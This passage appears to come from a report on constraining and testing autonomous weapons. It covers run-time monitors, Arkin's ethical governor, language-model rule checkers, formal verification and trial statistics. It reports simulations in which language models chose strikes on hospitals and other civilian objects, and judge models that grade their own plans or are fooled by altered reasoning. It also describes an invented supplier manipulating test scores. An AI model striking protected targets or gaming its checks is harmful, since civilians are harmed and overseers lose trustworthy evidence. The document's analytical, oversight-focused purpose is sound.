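An encoded rule has no effect until some program on the weapon applies it. Engineers can build the rules into the program that chooses actions, add a separate program that blocks any action that breaks a rule, or have a language model read the rules and judge each plan. The choice affects how much anyone can prove about the weapon before launch.

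### Inside the decision program or outside it

A program that considers the rules while planning can look for a plan that obeys them. If the shortest way to a radar vehicle would bring the munition down near a clinic, the program can try another approach. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a research system for unmanned aircraft that works roughly like this. A planner labels each plan with what would go wrong, such as a collision or a breach of the Rules of the Air, and the decision program picks the plan with the least serious problem.

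The disadvantage is that engineers have a lot of software to check. A mistake anywhere in the decision program could let a forbidden attack through, and every update can introduce new mistakes. If the program is a trained network, the rule may be only a tendency the network learned from its training examples.

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. The planner can then be as complicated as its developers like, because its proposals take effect only if the monitor allows them. In the fictional munition, the monitor would check the five conditions for permission and keep the warhead unarmed until all five are met.

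This works only if the planner has no other way to arm the warhead and the warhead stays safe when the monitor crashes. A reviewer should ask about both, and about where the monitor gets its information. If it uses the same camera and detector as the planner, it will repeat the planner's mistakes about what is on the ground.

The monitor also has to keep checking after an attack begins. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second and needs two seconds to turn away cannot abort the attack in the last 100 metres, whatever the monitor detects.

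Most of the systems Dennis and Fisher surveyed only veto or rank actions that other software suggests. A munition in the air can't simply do nothing after a veto, so engineers have to give it a fallback, such as flying on or disarming, and check that the fallback obeys the rules too.

### Arkin's ethical governor, step by step

The best-known monitor for weapons is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech presented in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It works in seven steps:

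1. The robot's control software proposes an action. If the action involves lethal force, the governor intercepts it.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the rules that apply to the mission. They include the law of war, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and the current rules of engagement.
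4. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule requires the attack, the governor blocks it, so an attack that is merely lawful doesn't go ahead.
6. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and release points, starting with the most effective weapon, and looks up how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. If no combination is acceptable, it blocks the attack.
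7. It passes a permitted attack on to the weapons. If it has blocked the attack, the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor reports which rule was the obstacle.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi nearby. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

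The table behind the taxi decision had hypothetical entries for five levels of military importance and four of collateral damage. It permitted even high collateral damage at the top level of importance. Whoever filled in the table had therefore judged proportionality in advance for every future attack. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an earlier report in which Arkin called the first steps towards such a robot "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

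The scenarios also gave the governor information that a real weapon would have to obtain itself. Dennis and Fisher quote the team's "major assumption" that robots will be able to tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war". The cemetery test shows that the logic works when the software already has the cemetery on its map and has correctly identified the soldiers. If the cemetery were missing from the map, the governor would not apply the prohibition and would allow the attack.

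The governor's designers also wanted it to gather more evidence about a target from a military network and to alert the operator when it blocked an attack, but it can do neither without a link.

### Objections to the governor and Arkin's replies

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* argues that the steam engine comparison hides a conflict of interest. A factory owner wants the governor to work because a runaway engine may destroy the factory, but an armed force may want its governor to allow more attacks, and the force controls the settings. The paper also objects that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and leaves out conscience and dissent. Soldiers can refuse an order that troubles them, but the governor applies whatever rules someone has loaded.

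Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, goes further and argues that trying to build ethics into machines rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. On this view, a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. This seems a stronger argument against calling the software "ethical" than against using it, since a monitor that blocks attacks outside a search area can be useful without being moral.

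Arkin answers critics by pointing first to how people behave in war, calling the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Arkin proposes autonomous weapons only for limited uses, including high-intensity war between states and narrow missions with "bounded morality", where the machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers planned for. Arkin's examples of such missions are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone.

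*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* concedes that parts of Arkin's design are dated, but defends his standard that the system should do better than the average soldier rather than be perfect. Arkin based the comparison mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which soldiers admitted to war crimes. The standard is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether the governor meets it, because the simulations assumed accurate perception. Meeting it also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since the armed force would still control the settings.

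The two sides are closer on narrow missions. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still finds such targeting wrong because of the moral reasons behind the principle of distinction. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use the governor. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

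### Limits that the owner can't remove

One response to the conflict of interest is to build limits that even the weapon's owner can't change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", an idea from 1987 for weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent offensive use. A weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack would reassure rivals that its owner won't use it to strike first. The locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, though they constrain individuals rather than the state that owns the weapon.

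Patell and Guest call active shields speculative, partly because it is hard for a machine to recognise an attack. The owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy could disguise a real one to keep it locked. Rivals would also need to confirm that the lock works, that nobody can remove it, and that the owner isn't building other weapons without it. A boundary on the map is easier for the weapon to check, because it only has to work out its own position.

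The fictional munition could have a lock of that simpler kind, which would stop its crew from enlarging the search square. But the lock would also stop them from correcting a badly drawn square.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), whose executable rules of engagement came up earlier, relies on software and legal records rather than special hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that each AI system, including autonomous weapons, have a registry entry linking it to an identified legal person. The system would also carry machine-readable legal instruments, which software would evaluate at each act under the law then in force. The paper calls revoking a system's authority a "legal kill switch".

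Both features depend on communication, so a munition without a link can't receive changes in the law or a revocation of its authority. Authority that expires by itself would still work, because the munition needs only a clock to apply it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to a platform that Nvidia announced in September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine a misbehaving AI agent. Running a weapon's monitor on separate hardware would likewise make a fault in the planner's computer less likely to disable the monitor.

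### A language model that reads the rules

A language model can accept rules written as ordinary sentences, including those that no engineer has managed to encode. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (April 2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues built such a system for a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. It directs drones, ground vehicles and robots under 30 written rules: ten rules of engagement, ten on procedure and ten on what each machine can do.

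1. A person types a command, or a drone sends an alert.
2. A search program compares the wording with all 30 rules and picks the three most similar.
3. The software combines the command, the machines' current positions and the three rules into one prompt.
4. The language model writes a plan, in the form of a list of machines and commands.
5. The same model, with different instructions, judges whether the plan follows the rules.
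6. After the machines have acted, it judges whether they did what the plan required.

Solanki and colleagues tested four open-weight models, compressed to 4 bits, on the same ten missions, using a desktop computer without a graphics chip. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded in all ten and took an average of 4.17 seconds per mission. Qwen-2.5-7B took 6.79 seconds and scored 0% in the policy category.

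That 0% reflects a single failure by Qwen-2.5-7B. The percentages for the five categories fit a total of ten missions only if the policy category contained one mission, probably the order to send every machine to the east gate. Ten successes are also far too few to show how often Gemma-2B would fail in use.

The category scores are also the judging model's own verdicts, so a model that passes plans more readily gets a better score for the same plans. A model that misses a problem while planning may well miss it again while judging, although Solanki and colleagues call the second check independent. Gemma-2B also passed all ten missions under a stricter criterion. Its F1-score, an accuracy measure that is 1 when there are no errors, was 0.95, the score that one wrong verdict in ten would produce.

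### How a relevant rule can go unread

For each decision, the model receives only three of the 30 rules. The search program ranks the rules partly by word overlap, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. One of the ten missions begins with the alert "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate".

| Rule | Words shared with the alert | Different words in both | Overlap |
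|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure for inspecting unknown vehicles | 2 ("unknown", "vehicle") | 17 | 0.12 |
| If noncombatants may be present, only observe and report | 1 ("is") | 18 | 0.06 |
| No lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent | 1 ("is") | 22 | 0.05 |

The program also compares the texts letter by letter, so these figures are only part of the score. But in Solanki and colleagues' example of this kind of alert, the program picked the rules on inspecting vehicles, identifying people and protecting restricted zones, but not the rules on noncombatants and lethal force. The rule on lethal force is labeled "critical", but the program ranks rules by similarity rather than importance.

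Civilians whom nobody has noticed yet can't appear in an alert, so the alert will often have little in common with the rule that protects them. A judge that works from the same three rules can't detect that this one is missing. All 30 rules come to only a few hundred words, so engineers could put the whole list in every prompt. With a longer list, they could at least include every prohibition on force each time. Even then, nobody could be sure that the model would follow the rules.

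### Models that know the rules and break them

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models do when they can choose targets themselves. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulated crises. In each crisis, one model controlled six fictional states for 14 turns, choosing three actions per state each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military targets, on dual-use infrastructure such as power stations, and on civilian objects such as hospitals and refugee camps.

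| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian object | Such strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian object only about 1.4% of the time, though these were strikes on places such as hospitals. The data do not show a clear difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. The models also chose targets with higher estimated casualties as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a rough casualty figure based on past conflicts, and the average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a test of a single decision would miss.

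The models were playing governments, which is very different from steering a munition, and their options included a hospital as a target. If engineers leave an action out of the list that the software can carry out, no language model can choose it, however badly it reasons, so this is more reliable than instructing the model not to choose it.

Newer tests show that models can do well on questions about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. GPT-4o tied for first place, although it had struck civilian objects in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.9%, although a model of the same family and size had failed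 the policy mission at the checkpoint.

The tasks differ too much for the gap to be explained exactly, but picking the correct rule from three options is clearly easier than remembering it while pursuing a goal. Small models also did badly in WARBENCH, where they had to write their own recommendations. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better on all these tests. A reviewer still needs results from a task where the model has to act and obeying the rule makes its goal harder to reach.

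Johns and colleagues also found that a few models refused to answer questions containing terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". If a language model has any part in authorising attacks, the software around it should treat a refusal to answer as a "no" to the attack.

On this evidence, a language model is more useful before launch, when it can help lawyers look for gaps in the rules and people can check its suggestions. If a weapon carries one, a separate monitor should check everything the model proposes.

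### What a proof can establish at each layer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. How much engineers can prove depends on which part of the weapon they want to verify.

The decision logic is the easiest part to verify. The munition's five conditions can each be true, false or unknown, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If the munition can be in one of four modes, such as searching or returning, there are 972. Adding a clock that counts the 3,600 seconds of the mission brings the total to about 3.5 million. A program called a model checker can check all of these combinations and every step between them. Ten cooperating munitions, however, have about 7.5 × 10²⁹ combinations even without the clock, so engineers would have to simplify the problem or prove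 things about each munition separately.

If the model checker finds a way to break a rule, it outputs the steps that lead there. Suppose engineers want to prove that the munition never attacks once it has regained contact after the commander has called off the attack. The checker might find this sequence:

1. The link fails at minute 5, and the condition "not withdrawn" becomes unknown.
2. The commander sends an abort order at minute 12, and it doesn't arrive.
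3. The link returns at minute 30. The munition receives a routine signal from the operator's station, so "not withdrawn" becomes true.
4. The munition attacks.
5. A second later, the station sends the abort order again.

A tester could easily miss this, because it happens only if the munition finds a target within that one second. Engineers could fix it by keeping the condition unknown until the station confirms that no abort order is waiting.

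Dennis and Fisher report that ETHAN's developers used a model checker in a similar way and showed that the program chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only when every other available plan was worse.

A proof about the logic doesn't automatically apply to the code that implements it. Proving that the code matches the logic takes much more work, but researchers in Australia did it in 2009 for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A core like this can stop a faulty planner from overwriting the monitor's memory.

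Neural networks are harder, because nobody can write down in logic what a radar vehicle looks like. Engineers instead prove that small changes to a picture can't change the output by much. Take a very simple network that calculates a score from two measurements, a and b:

score = 0.6a − 0.4b + 0.3

Suppose a small change to the picture can move a anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, and b anywhere between 0.10 and 0.20. The score is highest when a is 0.80 and b is 0.10, which gives 0.48 − 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.74. No change of this size can therefore lift the score above the munition's threshold of 0.80.

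In a real network, engineers repeat this through many layers, and the ranges become too wide. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. More exact methods avoid this by tracking whether each unit is on or off, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits.

Researchers at Stanford found a way to rule out most combinations without checking each one, and in 2017 they used it to prove properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of the system's networks had 300 such units and about 13,000 parameters. Verification tools have since handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, and one competition has included a network with about 138 million. However, proofs for large networks cover only tiny changes to the input picture, and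 most published proofs are for programs that label a whole picture rather than detectors that must also find the object in it.

Such a proof applies only to pictures very close to one the engineers already have. It may cover every pixel becoming 1% brighter or darker, but turning a lorry by 20 degrees or covering it with snow changes the pixels far more. The proof also shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a particular bus for a radar vehicle, the proof may only guarantee that it will keep doing so when the light changes slightly. If engineers compress the network afterwards, they have to prove everything again.

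| Layer | What engineers can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | No combination of conditions leads to a forbidden attack | Whether the conditions match reality |
| Code | The program does what the logic requires | Hardware faults, and whether the specification is right |
| Neural network | Small changes to a given picture do not push the score past the threshold | All other pictures, and whether the label was right to begin with |
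| Match between label and world | Nothing | How often the label is wrong, which only tests can estimate |

The result for the whole weapon is therefore a conditional:

perception is right → the rule holds

A proof can show that the munition will not break its encoded rules if its position, clock and labels are correct. If any of these are wrong in 2% of attacks, up to 2% of attacks may break a rule, however good the proof is. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado could have had such a proof, because only its label for the aircraft was wrong.

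A manufacturer that calls a weapon "formally verified" should be able to state which layer the proof covers and what the proof assumes. The assumptions are often more useful to a reviewer, because each one can be tested.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

A theorem from 1936 seems to limit what anyone can prove about software. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses it to argue that no computer can always recognise the morally right choice, even with all the information it needs.

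In one example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software that controls a railway switch. A robot has the complete code and must decide whether the software would ever send a train towards people working on the track. If it would, the robot should keep the engineer in custody. Otherwise, it should let the engineer go. One choice is clearly right, but no program can make it correctly for every possible piece of switch software.

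The reason is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that works as follows:

1. D receives the code of some program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input.
2. If H answers "yes", D runs forever.
3. If H answers "no", D stops.

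When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Englert and colleagues then show that it is also impossible to determine for every program whether a particular instruction, such as the one that moves the switch, will ever run, even if the programs are guaranteed to finish quickly.

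The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on the fictional munition. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, while a reviewer has to examine only one. Englert and colleagues accept that some programs are easy to check, such as those without loops. Engineers can write the monitor this way, and its 243 combinations of conditions would not prevent a proof. The theorem also assumes inputs of unlimited length, whereas the munition has fixed memory and flies for an hour.

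The robot's task is also harder than the reviewer's because it must never free a guilty engineer or detain an innocent one, so neither choice is a safe default. A reviewer can play safe by rejecting any software that comes without a proof. This will exclude some safe software, but its makers can rewrite it in a form that is easier to check.

Englert and colleagues oppose the development of autonomous weapons. For any that do exist, they recommend roughly that manufacturers should have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. They also worry that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse an unlawful attack as a mathematically unavoidable exception. That excuse would fail for any rule that the monitor could have enforced, because the government could have insisted on software proven to obey that rule.

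## Test how often the weapon would choose wrongly

A proof that the fictional munition obeys its encoded rules assumes that it labels objects correctly, which engineers can't prove. Testers therefore have to estimate how often it would mistake a bus or a farm lorry for a radar vehicle. They give it many chances to make that mistake and count how often it does.

Testers need to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the munition accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of civilian vehicles that it accepts as targets. A single accuracy figure is misleading. If the search square holds 5 radar vehicles and 500 civilian ones, a detector that labels everything as civilian is right 99% of the time but never finds a target.

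### From recorded pictures to flights with the link cut

In the cheapest stage, testers run the detector on recorded pictures that people have labelled and compare its answers with the labels. A computer can process tens of thousands of vehicles in an hour, so this is often the only affordable way to measure a very low error rate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the US military tests AI-enabled systems for operational use, calls for an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with their data. The test set should also contain examples unlike those in the training data.

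Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a detector can score well by memorising a flight if frames from that flight are in both the training set and the test set. Wrong labels also limit how small an error rate testers can measure. If people mislabelled one picture in 100, testers can't measure an error rate of one in 1,000 without rechecking the labels.

Recorded pictures don't change when the munition turns, so they can't test a whole mission. In a simulation, the munition's software flies through an artificial landscape, and testers can run thousands of missions with events that would be dangerous or rare in reality. For example, an ambulance can pull up beside the target just after the link fails, or the link can return one second before an attack. Simulation is good for finding faults in the lost-link behaviour but poor for measuring the false-alarm rate, because the detector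 is processing computer-generated images of lorries. Testers can check the simulation by repeating some of its missions in the field. If it predicted two false alarms and the real flights produced ten, running thousands more simulated missions won't correct the error.

Hardware trials use the munition's own camera and computer, running the compressed model it will carry. Testers can feed the same pictures to this computer and the developers' computer, and look at every case where the two disagree. They can also fly the camera and computer on an ordinary aircraft over public roads where they know there are no radar vehicles, so every "radar vehicle" the system reports is a false alarm. Such flights can cover thousands of real vehicles without using up a munition, but they don't show how the munition behaves in a dive.

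Only field trials test everything together. The munition flies with a dummy warhead over a range with real radar vehicles and a realistic number of civilian ones. Testers cut the link before the munition has found anything, after an operator has marked a target, or during the final dive, and in some trials they cut it in one direction only. The range's operators will probably require a separate radio link for ending the flight in an emergency. Testers have to make sure that the munition's software can't detect this link, because otherwise the weapon would still be in contact during the test.

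Field trials are expensive, and test ranges usually have much less traffic than real roads. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate a system. It also says that some enemy actions are hard to reproduce in a trial.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition chooses wrongly with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that a weapon with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

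(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed, all without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that the failure rate is a tenth as high takes ten times as many trials. If every trial destroyed a $50,000 munition, showing that the rate is below 1% would cost about $15 million, and showing that it is below 0.1% would cost about $150 million.

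The formula can also give the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a series of successes. After ten successes in ten trials, such as the small language model's ten completed missions at the simulated checkpoint, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After a single success, such as the Swedish drone's strike on a target it had chosen, it could be as high as 95%.

A test can allow one mistake, but testers then need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%. They have to decide how many mistakes to allow before they start, because a team that keeps adding trials until the results look good will pass too many bad weapons. Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to ask for a looser test, so a reviewer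 should check the original requirement.

The 299 trials also have to be independent and resemble the missions the weapon will fly. Testers who fly it past the same lorry in the same field 299 times learn very little about how it would treat other lorries. If 30 of the trials take place in snow and all succeed, the failure rate in snow could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 successful trials in snow.

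Testers can't test the weapon in every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces, and estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Twelve factors with six settings each give about 2.2 billion. Testers can instead use combinatorial testing, in which software picks a small set of trials that includes every pair of settings, such as snow with a low sun. For those twelve factors, fewer than a hundred trials can cover every pair. These trials are good for finding faults that two conditions cause together, but they don't show how often those faults will happen in real missions, where some pairs are more common than others.

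### Five targets among 500 civilian vehicles

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if civilian vehicles far outnumber targets. Suppose the commander's square contains 5 radar vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and the munition could examine them all. It detects 95% of the radar vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for radar vehicles.

- Correct detections: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
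- False detections: 500 × 0.01 = 5

Only 4.75 of the 9.75 detections are right, or about 49%. If the same detector were tested on 50 radar vehicles and 50 civilian ones, 99% of its detections would be right. A reviewer who sees a figure like 99% should ask what mix of vehicles the test used.

The result is worse if the intelligence was wrong and the radar vehicles have left. Every detection is then false, and the munition has a more than 99% chance of accepting at least one of the 500 civilian vehicles. An operator might notice that the square looks wrong and call off the search, but a munition without a link keeps searching.

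The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Score needed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct detections | False detections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.02% | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |

At the strictest setting, the munition misses three of the five radar vehicles. Commanders may then send more munitions to compensate, and each one can cause more false alarms. A stricter threshold also doesn't protect a civilian vehicle that the model misidentifies as a target with high confidence. Finally, a lower false-alarm rate is harder to demonstrate, since showing that it is below 0.02% requires testing the model on about 15,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

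The error rate has to be per vehicle over the whole mission, but manufacturers may report it per picture, which can be very different. If the munition took ten pictures of each vehicle, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake each time, it would wrongly accept almost 10% of the vehicles as targets, or about 48. Engineers can reduce the problem by requiring several pictures to agree. But real mistakes are not independent, because a lorry that looks odd in one picture will probably look odd in the next, so testers have to measure how much this helps.

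### When the mission doesn't look like the test

Armed forces seldom publish how well their weapons' detectors work in conditions that differ from their training data, so the public evidence comes mostly from civilian research. In 2019, researchers in Tübingen added artificial snow, fog, frost, blur and noise to ordinary and road photographs and ran standard object detectors on them. Performance fell to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Vehicles often cover fewer pixels in aerial images than in these ground-level photographs, so they may be even easier to miss in bad weather.

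New terrain can matter as much. WILDS, a collection of tests that a Stanford-led group published in 2021, includes one in which a model has to identify what a site is used for from satellite pictures. The standard model was right about 60% of the time on pictures from the same years as its training data. On later pictures, its accuracy fell to 53% overall and 32% in the worst region. This model classified buildings and land rather than vehicles, so the figures don't apply directly to the munition. But they show that an acceptable average can hide a region where the model is usually wrong.

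Many detectors can only assign the classes they were trained on, so they have no correct label for other types of vehicle. A detector whose classes are "radar vehicle", "lorry", "bus" and "car" may ignore a drilling rig with a folded mast or label it a radar vehicle. Testers should therefore collect pictures of the working vehicles people use in the region where the weapon will fly, including types that the developers left out.

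Camouflage can cause both missed targets and false alarms. A net hides a radar vehicle's outline, so the detection rate falls. If developers respond by training the model on vehicles under nets, it may start to misidentify farm lorries under tarpaulins as targets, so testers need to measure the false-alarm rate again after such a change. Disguises that an enemy designs to fool the model are harder to test for, because ordinary sampling is unlikely to include the most effective ones.

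All this would be less serious if the model's confidence scores fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, because the munition would then hold fire. In 2019, researchers at Google tested several methods meant to make such scores match how often a model is right. With every method, the scores became less reliable as the pictures differed more from the training data. Good calibration on normal pictures was also a poor guide to calibration on altered ones. Averaging several separately trained models worked best, but it takes several times as much computing power, which a small munition may not have.

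Testers can try the munition on a realistic mix of traffic in each condition, such as snow or a new region, and count how many of the objects that scored at least 0.80 really were radar vehicles. If the share is much lower in snow than in summer, the threshold protects people much less in snow. The commander can then rule out launches in snow or require a higher score. The weather can change after the link fails, however, so the munition also needs a way to recognise snow by itself.

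### How a required score can be met on paper

A government that asks only for a high score gives its suppliers a reason to produce one even if the system is unreliable. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) describes two invented cases about radars that detect drones. In one, an armed force requires 85% accuracy. The supplier trains and tests its model only on data from fine weather, and an employee adjusts the figures until the model passes. The supplier refuses to disclose its test method, calling it a trade secret. During a hailstorm the system reacts too early, and the base is destroyed. In the other case nobody cheats, but the model's data included only fixed-wing drones, and it misses one with rotors.

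Repeated testing alone can have the same effect. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87% by luck and pass. Testing that version again on a second set of pictures would reveal the inflated score.

Janssens and Middeldorp want suppliers to register the design of their tests in advance, including the data they will use and any later updates. This would make failed attempts much harder to hide, and a reviewer could ask for the contract to require it. They also argue, more debatably, that requiring a model to prove early on that it can tell military from civilian objects can hold back innovation, because the answer depends on the context. That is a fair point about a radar still in the laboratory, but before a munition that will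 choose targets without a link enters service, someone has to establish whether it can make that distinction in its intended context.

### What American guidance asks of testers

*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the US Navy's research centre CNA, compared the Pentagon's testing methods with its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive required weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The study found that existing methods did not account for this. They could not cover the huge number of possible internal states and surroundings or catch unexpected behaviour, and scripted tests could not establish whether operators should trust the machine.

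The 2024 manual addresses some of this. Besides the independent test set, it entitles testers to the developers' training data and model details, and tells them to consider how compression affects the model. It also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the conditions where the weapon will operate. After fielding, testers are supposed to help detect when incoming data start to differ from the data the model was trained on, so that users can return to an earlier version. This works for a drone that comes back, but a munition that loses its link and then explodes may send back no pictures of what it hit, so its users may never learn about a false alarm.

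The manual covers detectors trained on labelled pictures, but not generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense planned to add both once test procedures had matured. If a munition carried a language model as well as a detector, the manual would have no procedure for testing the language model.

The 2025 guidebook is non-binding advice for earlier stages of development. One of its more useful ideas is to certify a system for one task at a time, as armed forces do with trainees. The fictional munition might be certified to find one class of radar vehicle on open farmland in summer, and need more tests before anyone used it in a town. The guidebook also warns that users find new purposes for their weapons. Its example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings,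 which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. If a crew found a new use for the munition, its test results might no longer apply.

The Department of Defense published a companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025. These documents change often. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, records a change to the main procurement instruction in April 2026. The test report should therefore name the versions the testers followed.

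### AI agents in command posts

The command posts that plan such missions are already starting to use language models. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether such systems can be tested rigorously. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

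The figure of 299 trials also rests on two of these assumptions: that repeated trials are independent samples of the same process, and that results stay valid until somebody changes the system. An agent with a memory can violate both. It may start its 200th trial with notes from the previous 199, and it can keep changing in service while its version number stays the same. A detector whose parameters are fixed at launch doesn't have this problem.

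Testers also have to look at how an agent reached its answer. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving two units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, is harmless. Moving the second would leave the main force unprotected an hour before its attack. A tester who classed both proposals as "moves a unit" and checked only the first would miss the danger. Using another language model to judge the agent's steps is quick but unreliable. In one experiment they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judging models' false positives by up to 90%.

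They conclude that tests can't currently support a broad claim that such a system is safe to use. Where the methods are mature enough, tests can support narrower claims, for instance that an agent stays within a defined role, that software checks its most serious actions against fixed rules, or that its answers vary within a stated limit from run to run. Where evidence is missing, they want someone to take responsibility for the remaining risk and the approval to have an expiry date. They base these conclusions on a review of other people's work and on reasoning about scenarios, not on new measurements. The conclusions don't cover conventional machine learning, which includes the munition's detector. They would matter if an agent had proposed the search square, because no test of the detector would reveal that the agent had put the square in the wrong place.

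### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after scandals over weapons that did not work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut most of its staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Hegseth wrote in the order that some of the office's work was redundant and nonessential, and concluded that the office was slowing the delivery of new weapons. Former senior officials accepted that the cuts might speed up delivery but feared the loss of independent oversight.

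The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. They also lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

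A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics in Congress, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published, takes these figures from the audit:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |

The order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that managed the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff lost access to the central data for about two months. Such access matters especially for learned models, because testers need old results to notice that a new version has become worse at something.

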